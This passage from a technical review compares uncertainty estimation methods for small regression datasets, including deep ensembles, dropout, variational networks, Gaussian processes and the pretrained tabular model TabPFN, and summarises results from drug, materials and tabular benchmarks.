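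The network also has fewer examples to learn from, which hurts more when its predictions are still improving quickly with added data. Interpolating between dropout's scores on Kin8nm suggests that training on 40 examples instead of 50 would worsen the CRPS by about 6%. On Concrete, where extra data helped less, training on 400 instead of 500 would worsen it by about 1%.

Cross-validation avoids most of this trade-off. With 30 shipments, the company could make ten groups of three and, for each group, train an ensemble on the other 27 shipments and record the pooled errors on the three left out. All 30 shipments then contribute to the rescaling factor, and its error falls from 29% to roughly 13%. The company can then train a final ensemble on all 30. This makes eleven ensembles instead of one, but each trains quickly on so little data. If the noise variance has collapsed, the correction should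 add a constant variance instead of multiplying the variance that remains. Zhan and colleagues did not test any correction to their ensemble.

### Ensembles after calibration: 22 drug datasets

Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, did calibrate their ensembles before comparing them. They used 22 datasets, each with between 475 and 13,094 compounds, on how the body absorbs and processes drugs and whether the drugs are toxic. Nine of the datasets are regression tasks. They kept clusters of similar molecules together when splitting the data, so few test molecules closely resembled any in the training set.

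They compared eleven methods. Five used a single neural network, five used ten networks, and the last was LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They split each dataset into five parts in ten ways, tested on every part, and repeated this with five random seeds, which gives 250 scores per method and dataset. They set aside about 20% of each training portion for calibration.

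They trained their regression networks on absolute or squared error, without a variance output. The "deep ensemble" therefore used the disagreement between its members plus one constant noise variance, fitted on the calibration set. The study tests the value of ensembling but not of the Gaussian loss. The table gives each method's average rank on the interval score for 90% intervals across the nine regression datasets, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

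| Method | One model | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.33 | 6.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.67 | 2.67 |
| SWAG | 7.78 | 5.00 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 9.22 | 3.44 |
| Variational last layer | 8.33 | 4.00 |
| LightGBM | 3.56 | – |

Combining ten networks improved the average rank of every neural method, which is good evidence for ensembling on datasets of this size. But the standard ensemble was the weakest of the five ensembles. The best method, the dropout ensemble, used networks with the same design and training but kept dropout on during prediction. Fredsgaard and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and LightGBM, single-network dropout or any other ensemble, though with nine datasets only large differences would be detectable.

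LightGBM ranked first on three of the nine datasets and had a better average rank than the deep ensemble, even though its intervals had the same width for every molecule in a dataset (on a logarithmic scale for four of the datasets). A more accurate mean can make up for an interval width that doesn't adapt to the input.

On the benchmark's own measures of predictive accuracy, LightGBM ranked first on more of the 22 datasets than any other method, but its rank varied from first to last. The dropout ensemble ranked first less often but rarely did badly. On the interval score, it ranked between first and fourth on every regression dataset. Fredsgaard and colleagues recommend using both as baselines, because a new method could look impressive if it were compared only with the one that suits the data badly.

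They also checked how often a smaller study would have found the same best method. Testing on one held-out part of the data with one random seed identified the method with the best overall interval score in 39% of cases. That is better than the 9% expected from guessing among eleven methods, but a single split would still usually pick the wrong one. For the same number of test scores, testing once on each of the five parts recovered the full ranking better than testing on one part with five seeds, so the choice of test molecules matters more than the networks' starting weights.

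Tuning was even less stable. Tuning on one validation split gave the same settings as tuning on five in under 20% of cases, for both LightGBM and neural networks.

### Variational networks on titanium dioxide

A variational network's prior might help when data are scarce. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* by training models to predict the energies of titanium dioxide structures and the forces on their atoms, first on 6,330 structures and then on 1,265. They also predicted the energies of 7,165 small molecules from the QM7 dataset. Their MSE ensemble of five networks has no noise variance, but this matters less here than for shipments because the targets come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which have little random noise.

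They tried two variational networks, a standard one with independent Gaussian weights and a "radial" one that links the sizes of the weight changes. Errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Training data | Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, full | Ensemble | 6 | 9 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| | Standard variational | 21 | 39 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
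| | Radial variational | 21 | 38 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20% | Ensemble | 35 | 291 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| | Standard variational | 54 | 259 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| | Radial variational | 77 | 466 | 58 | 0.05 |
| QM7 | Ensemble | 7.1 | 15.2 | −4.3 | 0.14 |
| | Standard variational | 7.7 | 13.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial variational | 7.5 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The ensemble had the best NLL and mean absolute error in all three cases. On the reduced titanium dioxide data, its RMSE of 291 shows that it made a few enormous errors, but it must have predicted high uncertainty for most of them. Its NLL was −3.3, whereas a constant standard deviation equal to that RMSE would have given a far worse NLL of about 0.2. The ensemble members evidently disagreed much more where the predictions were worst.

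A good calibration error can be misleading. On the reduced data, the radial network had the best calibration error but by far the worst NLL, because it predicted small uncertainties for the few points where its errors were extreme.

Some evidence suggests that a prior helps. The standard variational network had a lower RMSE than the ensemble on the reduced data and on QM7, and both variational networks had much lower force RMSEs on the reduced data. But the difficulty was partly due to learning energies and forces together. When Farris and colleagues trained on energies alone, the RMSEs on the reduced data fell to between a fifth and a third of their previous values, and the ensemble was the most accurate. Its advantage in estimating uncertainty held at both dataset sizes, though even the smaller dataset, with 1,265 structures, is much larger than one with 30.

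### Gaussian processes and pretrained models

A Gaussian process starts with assumptions about how smoothly the target varies, whereas the neural methods above must learn from the small dataset alone. Two recent texts recommend Gaussian processes for small datasets, though neither reports a test to support the advice. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) calls standard Gaussian processes the most practical baseline for many small materials datasets and warns that neural ensembles may overfit. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends Gaussian processes for up to roughly 1,000 points when each point needs a computationally demanding simulation.

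A Gaussian process needs a kernel that suits the data. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a kernel that compares molecules by the fragments they share. On the paper's 16 molecular datasets, the Gaussian process could be well calibrated but was substantially less accurate than a neural network.

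A newer option is a pretrained tabular model, of which TabPFN is the best known. Its developers train one large network in advance on artificial datasets:

1. Draw a random relation between inputs and targets, and generate a table of examples from it.
2. Hide some of the targets.
3. Adjust the network so that it gives the hidden targets a higher probability, and repeat with a new relation.

The company gives the model all 30 recorded shipments and the details of a new one, and the model returns a full distribution for the new arrival time without changing its weights. It was pretrained on data from many relations that could have produced similar tables, so its predictions can reflect the uncertainty that remains with only 30 examples. Because it doesn't train on the company's arrival times, it can't memorise them, which would make its variance collapse.

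In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 81 regression datasets with up to about 5,000 training rows. Without any calibration, the models' 90% intervals generally covered close to 90% of the targets. All seven had better average ranks on the CRPS and on every calibration measure than the conventional methods, which included a neural network and boosted-tree methods such as XGBoost. The neural network's intervals covered too few targets, and XGBoost's covered far too few even though they were the widest. Conformal calibration added little to the pretrained models, so users generally don't need to hold out data for it.

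Coverage was lower for every method in its worst-covered region of the inputs, but the gap was small for the best pretrained models.

Two other papers support this. *TabPFN* (2025) compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes on five real datasets. TabPFN had a better CRPS on all five and narrower 95% intervals on four, with coverage close to 95%. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) used the model to fill in maps of soil layers from a few ground measurements. On 4,000 simulated sections, its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the targets, and those from kriging, a Gaussian process for spatial data, covered 90.8%. Dropout intervals from a neural network built for the task covered 13.9%.

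Gaussian processes did better than deep ensembles in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which used default settings for both methods. The table shows interval scores for 95% intervals, divided by the standard deviation of the target. Lower scores are better, and a Gaussian forecast that ignores the inputs would score about 4.7 on a Gaussian target. The first six rows use known formulas with very little added noise, and the last two use standard regression benchmarks.

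| Problem | Inputs | Training examples | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Elevators | 18 | 180 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 320 | 0.97 | 1.20 |

The Gaussian process clearly beat the other methods on Griewank, where its kernel suited the function. On Rosenbrock, it gained little from extra data until Johnson and colleagues changed the kernel. On Buckling with 40 examples, its intervals were far too narrow, and nearly all of its score of 1.57 was a penalty for targets that fell outside them. A Gaussian process can therefore be unreliable with few examples, because its settings have to be estimated from them. The same group developed the Gaussian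 process software, so its defaults may be better than those most users would get elsewhere.

TabPFN, by contrast, tends to give intervals that are too wide when the data contain no noise. In five examples with 20 noise-free points, *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) found that TabPFN's intervals often spanned much of the target's range and that its mean flattened out real oscillations.

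It can also be overconfident. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested it on nine problems. The model's own intervals covered between 88% and 95% of the targets, while conformal versions covered about 95%. On one problem, raising the coverage from 89% to 96% doubled the average length of the intervals. On another, raising it from 94.5% to 95% made them less than 1% longer.

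None of these comparisons included a deep ensemble trained with the Gaussian NLL, so the evidence for preferring a pretrained model on a few hundred rows is indirect. The difference in coverage is large, however. Zhan and colleagues' ensemble covered between 39% and 89% of the targets on datasets this small, while pretrained models came close to 90% on most of the datasets Zhao and colleagues tested. A direct test would train both on the same small samples, use early stopping and a cross-validated correction for the ensemble, and redraw the data enough times to tell a real difference from chance.
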